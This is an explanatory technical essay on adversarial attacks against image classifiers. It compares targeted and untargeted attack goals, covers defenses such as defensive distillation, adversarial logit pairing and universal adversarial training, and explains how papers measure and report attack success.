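For an input x and a perturbation budget ε, let S(x) be the set of labels that an attacker can obtain:

S(x) = { C(x + δ) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }.

The set always contains the clean prediction, because δ can be zero. If the model classifies x correctly, then:

- a targeted attack can succeed if S(x) contains the target class t;
- an untargeted attack can succeed if S(x) contains any label besides y;
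- the model withstands every attack within the budget if S(x) contains only y.

A successful targeted attack proves that an untargeted attack can also succeed, because the target is a wrong label. But if a targeted attack fails, even a perfect one, that rules out only the target label.

In the four-class linear example, the input at the origin is 0.2 from class B, 0.5 from C and 1.5 from D. With a budget of 0.4, the set of reachable labels S(x) contains A and B, so an untargeted attacker always succeeds. A tester who tries one random target picks C or D two times out of three, and sees the model keep the correct label. The gap between the two success rates can be far larger with a thousand classes. If every image had exactly one reachable wrong label, random targets would succeed on about 0.1 percent of images, while an untargeted attacker could fool the model on all of them.

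Testers can thus overrate a defense by checking too few labels or by using an attack too weak to find labels that belong to S(x). Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one working attack is enough to break a defense, so a defender has to show that no attack can work.

### Are targeted attacks stronger or weaker?

Carlini and Wagner call untargeted attacks "strictly less powerful" than targeted ones. Lindqvist (2021), however, concludes in *Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples* that targeted attacks are much weaker, and cites *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* for the same view.

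Lindqvist attacked small, undefended classifiers with and without a random target label and compared the remaining accuracy. The CIFAR-10 model labelled 84.3 percent of clean images correctly. The last column of the table gives the largest share of images that could have received the target label, since any image given that label is misclassified and doesn't count towards accuracy.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, random target | Accuracy, untargeted | Target reached, at most |
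|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner L2, κ = 0 | 84.0% | 8.5% | 16.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner L2, κ = 40 | 85.7% | 7.9% | 14.3% |
| Projected gradient descent | 44.9% | 10.9% | 55.1% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 46.4% | 17.6% | 53.6% |

The two Carlini-Wagner rows mostly record failed attacks. The method has no fixed budget, and in Carlini and Wagner's own tests it reached a random target on every CIFAR-10 image. In Lindqvist's test, the model can have assigned the target label to at most 16 percent of images, and it had already misclassified 15.7 percent before the attack. With κ = 40, accuracy rose above its clean level, which a working attack cannot cause. The failures are more likely due to the settings or the implementation than to the attacker's goal.

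The other two rows may reflect a real difference. Under a fixed budget, a targeted attacker cannot produce some target labels, while an untargeted attacker can use whichever wrong label is nearest. A targeted attack therefore succeeds less often but achieves more when it does.

The format of the 2017 contest also put targeted attacks at a disadvantage. The organisers first ran every attack to produce altered images and then ran every defense on those images, so an attack had to work on models it had not been built for. At the time, even targeted attacks that almost always produced the chosen label on a known model rarely produced it on other models.

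Lindqvist then tested the Target Training defense mainly with untargeted attacks, which is the right choice for a defender whichever attack is "stronger". But the experiments show that testers have to define "any wrong label" carefully. Target Training gives a ten-class model twenty outputs. In the version that needs no adversarial examples, each training image appears twice, once with its label i and once with i + 10. At test time, the model adds each pair of outputs.

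In one test, Lindqvist attacked the twenty outputs directly. An attacker who accepts any output other than i can succeed without causing a mistake, because the full model counts i + 10 as the correct answer. That probably explains why accuracy was 76.3 percent when projected gradient descent attacked the twenty outputs, but only 7.1 percent when it attacked the ten combined ones.

### Defensive distillation

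Defensive distillation looked robust because the attack used to test it was weak. The goal was not the problem. Training takes four steps:

1. Train a network whose softmax divides every logit by a constant T, called the temperature.
2. Record the probabilities that this network gives for each training image.
3. Train a second network of the same design to reproduce those probabilities, again dividing by T.
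4. Use the second network with T set to 1.

The developers tested the defense with the saliency-map attack, a source/target attack that changes few pixels. For each of 100 images, they tried to produce each of the nine wrong labels by changing up to 112 pixels. With T = 100, the attack's success rate fell from about 95 percent to 0.5 percent on MNIST, and from about 88 percent to 5 percent on CIFAR-10.

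These tests covered every wrong label, so they included every outcome an untargeted attacker would accept. If the attack had reliably found the reachable labels, a success rate of 0.5 percent would also have been strong evidence of untargeted robustness.

Dividing by T during training makes the network produce logits about T times as large. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the absolute values of the logits on MNIST summed to an average of 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one. If the cat picture's logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 become 200, 100 and 10, the label is still "cat". But the probability of "fox" drops to about 3 × 10⁻⁸³, which a computer using 32-bit numbers rounds to zero, and the probability of "cat" rounds to exactly 1. The computed gradient of these probabilities is then zero, so an attack that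 follows it makes no progress, although the boundaries between the classes may be as close as before.

Using the logits avoids the vanishing gradient, but the saliency-map attack also treats all the other classes alike, and larger logits magnify this flaw.

Carlini and Wagner made small repairs to the attack. They divided the logits by T before applying softmax, so that the gradient no longer vanished. They also scored each pixel by the rise in the target class minus the rise in the other classes, instead of multiplying the two effects. Against a distilled network, the repaired attack reached its target on 96.4 percent of MNIST images and changed 4.7 percent of the pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded 86 percent of the time and needed to change more pixels. Carlini and Wagner concede that this comparison is not entirely fair, since they had tuned the attack to distilled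 networks.

In their second paper of 2016, Carlini and Wagner attacked distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks in the L0, L2 and L-infinity norms and made them output the target class every time. The L0 and L2 attacks needed slightly larger perturbations than on ordinary networks, and the L-infinity attack needed about the same. The fast gradient sign method still failed on distilled networks even when the attacker divided the logits by the distillation temperature T, and this remained unexplained.

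Here the attackers' choice of a targeted goal made their case stronger. A 100 percent targeted success rate means that they could get the specific wrong label they wanted, so they could also cause an untargeted error.

### Label leaking

Label leaking, in which a model infers the correct label from the perturbation, can make a defense look stronger than it is. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* describes an Inception v3 network trained on ImageNet images altered by the fast gradient sign method. The network correctly classified 76.6 percent of clean images and 86.2 to 88.7 percent of images altered by the same method.

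Accuracy under a competent attack can never exceed clean accuracy, since the attacker can always leave an image unchanged. A rise from 76.6 to 88.7 percent means the attack corrected the predictions for at least 12.1 percent of all images, more than half of those the network had misclassified.

The paper counts a label as leaked if the model correctly classifies an image attacked using the correct label but misclassifies the same image attacked without it. By this definition, 79 of the 10,000 test labels leaked in the MNIST classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues trained on adversarial examples in 2014. Nobody had noticed, because the attack caused far more errors than the leaks corrected.

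One remedy is to aim the step at the least likely class or a random one, so that the attack does not use the correct label. The paper compared training on several one-step attacks. The attacked column gives the range of accuracy under the fast gradient sign method, for budgets of 2 to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255.

| One-step attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
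| None | 76.8% | 36.7–40.7% |
| Away from the correct label | 74.9% | 79.3–85.3% |
| Away from the predicted label | 76.4% | 40.0–43.2% |
| Towards maximum entropy | 76.4% | 54.8–62.8% |
| Towards a random class | 76.4% | 72.5–76.5% |
| Towards the least likely class | 76.3% | 72.2–76.2% |

The inflated figures in the second row come from label leaking. Of the other methods, the two targeted ones gave by far the best results, although the test was untargeted. Training on the step towards maximum entropy, a form of confidence reduction, gave results about halfway between theirs and those of no adversarial training. The paper used the least likely class as the target in its main experiments.

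These gains did not extend to attacks with many steps. At a budget of 16, an iterated attack towards the least likely class cut accuracy to 1.5 percent on a network trained this way and 0.7 percent on an undefended one. The iterated untargeted attack cut accuracy to 23.2 percent on the trained network and 25.9 percent on the undefended one.

Every image that the targeted attack caused the network to misclassify was also open to an untargeted attacker, so a perfect untargeted attack would have left an accuracy of at most 1.5 percent. The untargeted version failed to find errors that the targeted version found, as in the two-pixel example, where only an attack aimed at "fox" succeeded. A tester who had run only the untargeted version would have wrongly concluded that the network resisted attacks on nearly a quarter of all images.

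### Adversarial logit pairing

#### Advice for attackers

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018. Seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, which deprive the attacker of a useful gradient without removing the adversarial examples. The researchers broke six of these seven defenses completely and one partially.

On MNIST and CIFAR-10 they used untargeted attacks. On ImageNet they attacked 1,000 random images, each with a random target class. They chose targeted attacks there because these are strictly harder and, in their view, a more meaningful test for a dataset with many similar classes.

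The advice is sound for people trying to break a defense. Two of the nine defenses claimed robustness on ImageNet, and the targeted attack reduced the accuracy of both to 0 percent when each was used alone. Confusion between similar classes, such as dog breeds, can't explain that result.

#### A defense that adopted the advice

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, applied the same advice to a defense. They were trying to make adversarial training work on ImageNet, where earlier attempts had left almost no accuracy under attacks with many steps. Ordinary adversarial training teaches a model that a clean picture and its altered copy have the same label. Kannan and colleagues also wanted the model to give the two pictures similar logits, so they minimised

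training loss + λ · average distance between f(x) and f(x′),

where f gives the logits, x′ is the altered copy of x, and λ sets the weight of the pairing term. They hoped that the model would learn to rely on meaningful features, such as the position of a cat's ears, and ignore the perturbation.

Kannan and colleagues cited the advice about random targets and the problem of similar dog breeds. On ImageNet, they used only targeted attacks, both for training and for measuring accuracy. Their tests included eight kinds of attack, each aimed at a random class or the least likely one, with an L-infinity budget of up to 16/255 and at most ten steps.

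"Adversarial Logit Pairing" reported each model's accuracy under whichever of the tested attacks lowered it most. Inception v3 trained with logit pairing reached 27.9 percent, compared with 3.9 percent for adversarial training without the pairing term and 1.5 percent for the best earlier defense. A ResNet-101 with logit pairing reached 30.2 percent.

The concern about dog breeds does not justify testing a defense against only one random target class. If some errors are harmless, a defender can list them and show that S(x) contains only the correct label and harmless ones. The random-target test leaves 998 other wrong labels unchecked, and many of those would be serious errors. Measuring accuracy helps a little, because an image misclassified as any of those labels still counts against the defense, but the attack isn't optimized to produce them.

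#### The attack on the released models

Engstrom and colleagues tested the ImageNet models released with the defense's code. They first used the attack included in that code, and accuracy fell substantially when they raised the number of steps from the default 20 to 100. They then wrote their own version of projected gradient descent and ran it until it stopped improving or reached 1,000 steps. The table compares the defense's claims with Engstrom and colleagues' results, all at a budget of 16/255.

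| Model | Goal | Steps | Correct label | Target label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, as reported | Targeted | up to 10 | 27.9% | not reported |
| ResNet-101, as reported | Targeted | up to 10 | 30.2% | not reported |
| Released residual network | Targeted, random class | up to 1,000 | 0.6% | 98.6% |
| Released residual network | Untargeted | up to 1,000 | 0.1% | – |

The last two rows use the same model and budget, so they isolate the effect of the attacker's goal. Switching from a targeted to an untargeted attack lowered accuracy by only half a percentage point. For targeted attacks, the original claims and the new result differ by more than 27 points. Those two results come from different models, so the number of steps may not explain the whole gap, but the test with 20 and 100 steps also suggests that the number of steps matters.

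The collapse therefore happened mainly because earlier attacks had stopped too soon. Testing the defense with targeted attacks, which are easier to defend against, was still a mistake, but correcting it would have changed little for this model at this budget. The comparison could not have shown a large effect, because the targeted attack had left almost no accuracy to lose. The choice of goal could matter more at a smaller budget, where the attacker can reach fewer labels.

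Engstrom and colleagues also examined the loss surface around individual images. Logit pairing sometimes made it bumpier and lowered the loss close to the original image. Gradient descent then needed more steps, so an attack limited to ten steps would make the defended network look robust. Given enough steps and perturbations of up to 16/255, gradient descent reduced the accuracy of both the defended and the ordinary network to roughly zero.

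Kannan and colleagues used targeted attacks during training. Standard adversarial training searches for the change that most increases the loss on the correct label. They instead searched for the change that most reduced the loss on another class, so each search covered only one of the 999 possible errors. They also included clean images in the training loss, which the standard method does not. Engstrom and colleagues list both differences but did not train a matching model with untargeted attacks, so their results don't show how much either choice weakened the defense.

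When Engstrom and colleagues contacted the developers, they acknowledged the result but replied that the figures in their own paper came from different models, which they had not released and were still investigating. The 0.6 percent figure therefore does not directly refute the 27.9 percent figure. However, a model trained with the same defense failed almost completely under a longer attack, so testing with a ten-step attack was not enough to establish the developers' claim.

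### Targeted runs as untargeted tests

Testers now often use targeted attacks to measure untargeted robustness. This avoids the mistake in the logit-pairing tests as long as the testers try many targets and count any wrong label as a failure of the defense. A model withstands all untargeted attacks exactly when no allowed perturbation can make it predict any wrong class, so trying every wrong class as a target is a complete untargeted test if each search always finds a successful perturbation when one exists.

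AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020, follows this approach. It combines four attacks:

- an untargeted version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size;
- a targeted version of the same method;
- a targeted attack that looks for the smallest successful change;
- an untargeted random search that needs no gradients.

Both targeted attacks try nine target classes per image. An image counts as robust only if the model still labels it correctly after each of the four attacks. When Croce and Hein compared targeted and untargeted versions, the targeted version gave equal or lower accuracy in nearly every case.

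Nine targets cover every wrong label on CIFAR-10 but fewer than 1 percent of them on ImageNet, so AutoAttack picks the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the clean image. This is a reasonable shortcut because untargeted examples often end up with a label that already had a high score. But it leaves out the other 990 wrong labels, and the nearest wrong label may have the lowest score, as it did in the linear cat example. AutoAttack's untargeted attacks can still find errors among those 990 labels.

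The targeted version of projected gradient descent maximises

(z_t − z_y) / (z_1 − (z_3 + z_4)/2),

where z_t and z_y are the logits of the target and the correct label, and z_1, z_3 and z_4 are the largest, third-largest and fourth-largest logits. If a defense multiplies every logit by 100, the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally and the value stays the same. Simply enlarging the logits, as defensive distillation did, therefore no longer hides the gradient.

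Targeted attacks are a poorer substitute for untargeted ones when the attacker cannot see the model. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* made adversarial examples on one Inception v3 network and tried them on another with the same design. Of the examples that fooled the first network, 56 percent of those from the fast gradient sign method also fooled the second, compared with 46 percent of those from the iterated untargeted attack. The iterated least-likely-class attack did the most damage to a known model, but only 13 percent of its successful examples also fooled the second network, even though any wrong label counted.

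Robustness tests from 2025 and 2026 still mostly count any wrong label as a failure. Sournac and colleagues used AutoAttack for their 2026 comparison of adversarial training methods, and He and colleagues' 2025 benchmark for tabular data includes only untargeted attacks. Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark of transfer attacks, which ranks attacks rather than defenses, reports results for both untargeted and targeted attacks. This difference makes sense, since researchers who compare attacks have more reason to ask whether the attacker can obtain a chosen label.

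### Defenses against universal perturbations

A universal perturbation can never fool more images than the best image-specific perturbations of the same size, so a model that withstands every image-specific perturbation of that size also withstands every universal one.

Athalye and colleagues report that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model kept 47 percent accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 0.031. If that were the model's true worst-case accuracy, no universal perturbation within the budget could change more than 53 percent of its labels. But the figure was measured against particular attacks, and a stronger one might lower it, so the 53 percent limit is not guaranteed.

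A model that resists universal perturbations may still be vulnerable to perturbations chosen separately for each image. Suppose half of a model's images change label only if the first pixel becomes at least 0.1 brighter, and the other half only if it becomes at least 0.1 darker. With a budget of 0.1, an attacker who chooses a change for each image can fool the model every time, but a universal attacker must apply the same change to every image and can fool the model on only half of them.

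Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried a simple defense in their 2016 paper on universal perturbations. They computed ten perturbations for the VGG-F network and trained it for five more passes through the data, adding one of the ten to each image with a probability of one half. A new perturbation computed for the retrained network changed 76.2 percent of the labels, compared with 93.7 percent before retraining. When they repeated the procedure, the figure rose to 80.0 percent, and further rounds never brought it below 76.2 percent.

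One likely reason is that the network had trained against a fixed set of patterns, while the attacker could compute a new one. Many universal perturbations exist for the same network, so if it learns to ignore ten of them, the attacker can still use others.

Universal adversarial training, which Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues proposed in 2018, updates the pattern throughout training. The two kinds of adversarial training differ in where the attacker's maximum is taken:

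- Separate perturbations: minimise the average over images of [ max over δ of loss(x + δ, y) ].
- Universal perturbation: minimise max over v of [ the average over images of loss(x + v, y) ].

The universal loss cannot exceed the loss with a separate perturbation for each input. Ordinary adversarial training therefore minimises an upper bound on the universal loss, but it may reduce clean accuracy by defending against attacks that a universal attacker cannot carry out.

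For each batch of images, universal adversarial training updates the network's weights to lower the loss, then updates the shared perturbation v to raise it and clips v to keep it within the budget. Shafahi and colleagues also cap each image's loss, because otherwise the attacker could raise the average loss by making the network extremely wrong on a few images, rather than changing the predicted labels of as many images as possible.

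Universal adversarial training also requires much less computation than ordinary adversarial training. Kannan and colleagues estimate that ordinary adversarial training takes roughly the normal training time multiplied by the number of attack steps, and their ImageNet runs took about six days on more than 50 graphics processors. Universal adversarial training needs about twice the computation of normal training. A variant that updates the weights and v from the same gradient computation adds almost none, which made the method practical on ImageNet.

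*Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations* keeps a separate pattern for each class during training, because a single pattern barely affects some classes. It reports higher clean accuracy and better resistance to universal attacks than training with one pattern for all classes.

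## How papers reported success and why their figures differ

"Attack success rate" can mean at least four different fractions, and many researchers instead report the share of images that the model still labels correctly. Switching between these fractions can change a result by more than 20 percentage points, even if the model, images and attack stay the same.

### One attack on 1,000 images

Suppose a model labels 800 of 1,000 test images correctly. An attacker picks a wrong target class for each image, never the class that the model already predicts, and runs a targeted attack. The results of this invented example are as follows:

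| Prediction after the attack | 800 images the model first had right | 200 images the model first had wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The target class | 420 | 80 |
| Another wrong label | 160 | 100 (30 changed, 70 did not) |
| The correct label | 220 | 20 |

The same run yields all of these figures:

| Metric | Images counted | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted success rate, all images | 500 now have the target label | 1,000 | 50% |
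| Targeted success rate, initially correct images | 420 now have the target label | 800 | 52.5% |
| Fooling ratio | 710 now have a different label from before | 1,000 | 71% |
| Untargeted success rate, initially correct images | 580 now have a wrong label | 800 | 72.5% |
| Error rate | 760 now have a wrong label | 1,000 | 76% |
| Accuracy under attack | 240 now have the correct label | 1,000 | 24% |

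The error rate includes 70 images whose wrong label never changed. The fooling ratio excludes those but includes the 20 images that the attack corrected. A sensible attacker would have left those 20 unmodified, so a strict tester would count an image as safe only if the model labels it correctly both before and after the attack. Accuracy after the attack is then 22 percent instead of 24. A paper could also report the fall in accuracy as 56 percentage points, or as 70 percent of the original accuracy.

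If an attack changes the label of an initially correct image, that image counts toward both the fooling ratio and the error rate. The two figures can therefore differ by at most the model's clean error rate, which allows a rough conversion between papers. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported a fooling ratio of 78.9 percent for their universal perturbation on GoogLeNet. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gave that network's clean error rate as 31.3 percent, so its error rate under the universal attack must lie between 47.6 and 100 percent. If the perturbation changed the labels of initially correct and initially misclassified images equally often, and corrected almost none of the misclassified ones, the error rate would be about 85.5 percent.

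### Top-1 and top-5 figures

All the figures above are top-1 figures, which count only the model's first answer. Top-5 accuracy counts an image as correct if the correct label is among the five highest-scoring classes. If the correct label stayed in the top five for 410 of the 760 errors in the example, top-5 accuracy would be 65 percent. A top-5 targeted success rate counts any image with the target in the top five. Compared with top-1, top-5 therefore makes the model look better when a paper reports accuracy and the attack look better when it reports targeted success.

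The choice can even reverse the ranking of two attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* gives both accuracies for an undefended ImageNet network under two iterated attacks, with L-infinity budgets on a scale of 0 to 255:

| *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* | Top-1, budget 2 | Top-5, budget 2 | Top-1, budget 16 | Top-5, budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the least likely class | 23.3% | 49.3% | 0.7% | 4.4% |
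| Away from the correct label | 31.4% | 43.1% | 25.9% | 28.8% |

With a budget of 2, the targeted attack does more damage by the top-1 measure, but the untargeted attack does more by the top-5 measure, probably because a targeted attack often leaves the correct label in the top five, as Zhang and Wu found. With a budget of 16, the targeted attack does more damage by both measures.

An attacker can also aim for a top-5 error. *Bandlimiting Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) tests a defense on images altered until the correct label has left the top five. The paper calls these examples stronger but easier to defend against, presumably because the defense only has to bring the correct label back into the top five. Its defense rates of over 97 percent against four attacks therefore aren't comparable with top-1 results.

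### What an average distortion leaves out

Researchers usually use average distortion to compare attacks that look for the smallest successful change. If half the attempts succeed after changing 2 percent of the pixels and the other half fail at a limit of 6 percent, the average is 2 percent over successes and 4 percent over all attempts. Papernot and colleagues gave both averages for their saliency-map attack on MNIST, 4.02 and 4.44 percent, and explained that failed attempts had used the maximum distortion. But with 2.9 percent of attempts failing at the 14.5 percent limit, the overall average should be about 4.3 percent, slightly below the reported 4.44.

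Averaging distortion over only the successful attempts can make the worse attack look better. Suppose attack A succeeds on three images with distortions of 1, 2 and 6, and attack B succeeds only on the first, with a distortion of 1.5. A's average is 3 and B's is 1.5, although B is worse on every image. One remedy is to count each failure as a distortion larger than any success and report the median, which is 2 for A and undefined for B because B fails on two of the three images.

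Carlini and Wagner averaged the size of the change over successful attacks only, but they printed the success rate beside each average, so readers can see when an average comes from few images. For the fast gradient sign method with the hardest CIFAR-10 targets, they give an average L-infinity change of 0.34 and a success rate of 1 percent. That average covers about ten of the 1,000 images.

A limit on distortion has a similar effect. In Papernot and colleagues' experiments, successful attempts changed 32 pixels on average. Carlini and Wagner ran the same attack without a limit on their own MNIST network, and it changed an average of 56 pixels for a random target and 180 for the hardest target. Papernot and colleagues stopped at 112 pixels, so an attempt that needed 180 would have counted as a failure and been left out of their average. The networks also differed, so the limit may not explain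 the whole gap.

Papers also differ in how they treat images the model already misclassifies. Suppose the 800 correctly classified images need an average change of 0.20 to receive a wrong label, and the other 200 need an average of 0.10 to receive a different label. Averaging over only the correctly classified images gives 0.20. DeepFool measures the change needed to alter the clean prediction and includes every image, which gives 0.18. Carlini and Wagner's rule for the easiest label on MNIST and CIFAR-10 counts the 200 errors as zero, which gives 0.16.

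#### One budget for everyone

In their DeepFool paper, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that their attack's changes were 5 times smaller than those of the fast gradient sign method on one MNIST network and 13 times smaller on CaffeNet. But they measured the two attacks differently. DeepFool used a separate distortion for each image, while the fast gradient sign method used a single ε for all of them, the smallest that made the network mislabel 90 percent of the data.

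If ten images need changes of 1 through 10, the average is 5.5, but a single budget must be 9 to fool nine of them. The comparison would therefore have favored DeepFool even if the two attacks had been equally good. DeepFool probably was better, since this effect is unlikely to explain a factor of 13, but the published ratios overstate its advantage. Carlini and Wagner avoided the problem by searching for the smallest successful ε for each image.

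#### Five ways to write an L2 distance

Szegedy and colleagues divided the L2 norm by the square root of the number of pixels, which gives a typical change per pixel, while Carlini and Wagner reported the undivided norm. Szegedy and colleagues' figure of 0.058 for a small MNIST network therefore looks thirty times smaller than Carlini and Wagner's 1.76 for random targets. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so multiplying 0.058 by 28 gives an undivided norm of 1.62, which is nearly the same as Carlini and Wagner's figure.

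Liu and colleagues also used the change per pixel, but on a scale of 0 to 255. Their typical change of 23 equals 0.09 on a 0-to-1 scale, about 14 times the distortion in the ostrich pictures. DeepFool's figures are the perturbation's norm divided by the image's norm. The L2 limit of 2,000 for universal perturbations applies to the perturbation's norm without dividing it, on the 0-to-255 scale.

L-infinity budgets can be ambiguous too. Goodfellow and colleagues used a budget of 0.1 on CIFAR-10, but they had rescaled the images so that pixel values had a standard deviation of about 0.5. Their budget is therefore not a tenth of the brightness range, and a reader has to undo the rescaling before comparing it with a later budget such as 8/255.

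### Eleven papers compared

The table covers the main papers on attacker goals, attacks and defenses from 2013 to 2018. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced the version of adversarial training that became the baseline for later defenses. "Changed label" means that the attack must change the model's prediction on the clean input, whether or not that prediction was correct.

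| Paper | Goal | Target class | Measure | Images | Limit on the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szegedy and colleagues, 2013 | Any error (MNIST); chosen label (ImageNet) | "Ostrich" for every ImageNet picture | Average distortion | MNIST training set; 64 random ImageNet pictures, initially correct | None |
| Goodfellow and colleagues, 2014 | Any error | – | Error rate, average confidence | MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets | L-infinity 0.25 (MNIST), 0.1 (rescaled CIFAR-10) |
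| Papernot and colleagues, 2015 | Chosen label | All nine wrong digits | Targeted success rate, share of pixels changed | 30,000 MNIST images | 14.5% of pixels |
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (DeepFool), 2015 | Changed label | – | Average L2 change as a fraction of the image's norm | Whole test or validation set | None |
| *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, 2016 | Any error, including after targeted attacks | Mainly the least likely class | Top-1 and top-5 accuracy | 50,000 ImageNet validation images | L-infinity 2 to 16 out of 255 |
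| Carlini and Wagner, 2016 | Chosen label | Easiest, random and hardest | Targeted success rate, average distortion over successes | First 1,000 test images (MNIST, CIFAR-10); 1,000 initially correct (ImageNet) | None |
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (universal), 2016 | Changed label | – | Fooling ratio | 50,000 ImageNet validation images | L-infinity 10 or L2 2,000, on a 0–255 scale |
| Liu and colleagues, 2016 | Any error; chosen label | Picked by hand, far in meaning | Accuracy; matching rate | 100 ImageNet images that all five networks had right | None in the main attack; typical shift about 23 out of 255 |
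| *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, 2017 | Any error | – | Accuracy under attack | MNIST and CIFAR-10 evaluation sets | L-infinity 0.3 (MNIST), 0.031 (CIFAR-10) |
| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | Any error (MNIST, CIFAR-10); chosen label (ImageNet) | Random | Accuracy; on ImageNet also targeted success rate | Full test sets; 1,000 random ImageNet images | As claimed for each defense |
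| Kannan and colleagues, 2018 (ImageNet tests) | Any error, after targeted attacks | Random or least likely | Top-1 and top-5 accuracy | ImageNet validation set | L-infinity up to 16/255 |

Goodfellow and colleagues reported a 99.9 percent error rate on a simple MNIST classifier. Papernot and colleagues' attack produced the chosen digit 97.1 percent of the time. In a third paper, one universal perturbation changed 93.3 percent of CaffeNet's labels. These figures measure different outcomes, so they can't be used to rank the attacks.

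Some pairs of figures can be compared directly. Kannan and colleagues compared their 27.9 percent accuracy with the 1.5 percent in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. Both figures are top-1 accuracies for Inception v3 under targeted attacks, on the same validation images and with the same budget. However, the released models did not maintain 27.9 percent accuracy under a longer attack.

Results from different conditions can also be compared if every difference made the test harder for the network with the better result. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept 82.1 percent accuracy under a one-step attack with a budget of 0.25. Kannan and colleagues' network, trained on examples made by projected gradient descent, kept 93.2 percent under a 40-step attack with a budget of 0.3. The second network faced a stronger attack with a larger budget, so it was almost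 certainly more robust.

Figures for the same defense can also differ. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* reports that its CIFAR-10 network has 50.0 percent accuracy against seven steps of projected gradient descent and 45.8 percent against twenty. Athalye and colleagues list 47 percent for the same defense. A rival defense with 48 percent accuracy could therefore look better or worse depending on which figure its developers cite.

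### Errors that were there before the attack

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether examples made for one MNIST classifier fooled others. In one pairing, the second classifier mislabeled 22.7 percent of them. But that classifier already mislabeled 21.2 percent of its unaltered training images, so nearly all of those errors may not have been due to transfer. The same examples caused a 2 percent error rate in a network with no training errors. Subtracting the clean error rate, or starting only from images that both models label correctly, avoids counting existing errors as transfer. Liu and colleagues took the second approach.

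Testing only images that the network initially classified correctly also changes accuracy figures. Athalye and colleagues mention a randomized ImageNet defense whose developers had reported 32.8 percent accuracy on such images. If the network classified 78 percent of clean images correctly, its accuracy under attack would be about 25.6 percent over all images. Athalye and colleagues then reduced the accuracy to 0 percent, which is the same with either denominator.

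In a targeted test, the model may already assign the target label to the unaltered image. If the test tries all nine wrong labels on a ten-class model, each image the model misclassifies before the attack gives one success without any change. These successes make up 2.2 percent of all attempts for a model with 80 percent clean accuracy. They almost never happen with random targets on ImageNet.

### Who picked the targets, and how many images

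Liu and colleagues chose their target labels by hand, so others can't apply their method to new images as they could a random or least-likely rule. They can still repeat the test exactly, because Liu and colleagues put their images and targets online. If those targets were harder than average, the reported matching rates understate how often a typical target label transfers.

Liu and colleagues' sample was also small. With 100 randomly chosen images, a measured rate near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The margin falls to about 3 points with 1,000 images and to less than half a point with 50,000. The sample was large enough to support their finding that target labels almost never transferred, but a difference of a few points between two of their networks may be chance.

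### Accuracy after a targeted attack

If accuracy is 24 percent after a targeted attack, 76 percent of the images have a wrong label, but the share with the target label could be anything from 0 to 76 percent. In the 1,000-image example it was 50 percent. The targeted success rate likewise can't be worked out from Kannan and colleagues' accuracy of 27.9 percent. Engstrom and colleagues reported both 0.6 percent accuracy and 98.6 percent targeted success for their attack on the released model, so the remaining 0.8 percent of images had some other wrong label.

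Testers who run several attacks also have to decide how to combine the results. Suppose one attack fools a model on images 1 to 60 out of 100, and another fools it on images 41 to 100. Each leaves 40 percent accuracy, so a tester who reports the lower of the two accuracies reports 40 percent. But the model misclassifies every image under at least one attack, so an attacker who can choose between them for each image reduces accuracy to 0 percent. Athalye and colleagues recommend keeping the best attack for each image. Kannan and colleagues describe their figures as the worst case among all the attacks they tried, which could mean either method.

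Randomized defenses need another rule for counting success, because the same altered image can receive different labels on different runs. For two such defenses, Athalye and colleagues also counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong ten times out of ten. An image that fools the model on 90 percent of independent runs passes this test only 35 percent of the time. Under this rule, their attack on the randomized ImageNet defense still succeeded on every image.

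### Reporting in 2025 and 2026

Recent benchmarks usually make the attacker's goal clear. The 2025 benchmark for tabular data by He and colleagues tests only untargeted attacks and explains why, so it needs no rule for choosing target labels. The 2026 comparison of transfer attacks by Wang and colleagues lists untargeted and targeted success separately and notes that the two kinds of attack ran for different numbers of iterations.

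For defenses, standard test suites have removed many of the other differences in how papers measure success. Sournac and colleagues' 2026 comparison of training methods uses AutoAttack, which fixes the target rule and combines its four attacks image by image. The paper's summary figures, however, average accuracy over clean and attacked images, so readers need both parts to compare them with an ordinary accuracy under attack. With equal numbers of clean and attacked images, 69.90 percent could mean 85 percent on clean images and 54.8 percent under attack, or 80 and 59.8.

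### The minimum a report should state

Athalye and colleagues offer a model of a complete claim about a defense. It gives an accuracy, a norm, a budget and the attacker's access to the model. It doesn't say whether the attack was targeted. A usable report needs at least the following:

- the goal, and whether success means missing the correct label, changing the clean prediction or reaching a target;
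- the rule for choosing targets, and whether a target can be the clean prediction;
- the number of images, how the testers selected them, and how many the model had right before the attack;
- the norm, the budget and the pixel scale, or, for attacks without a budget, how failures enter the average distortion;
- the attacker's access, the number of steps and restarts, and the rule for combining several attacks.

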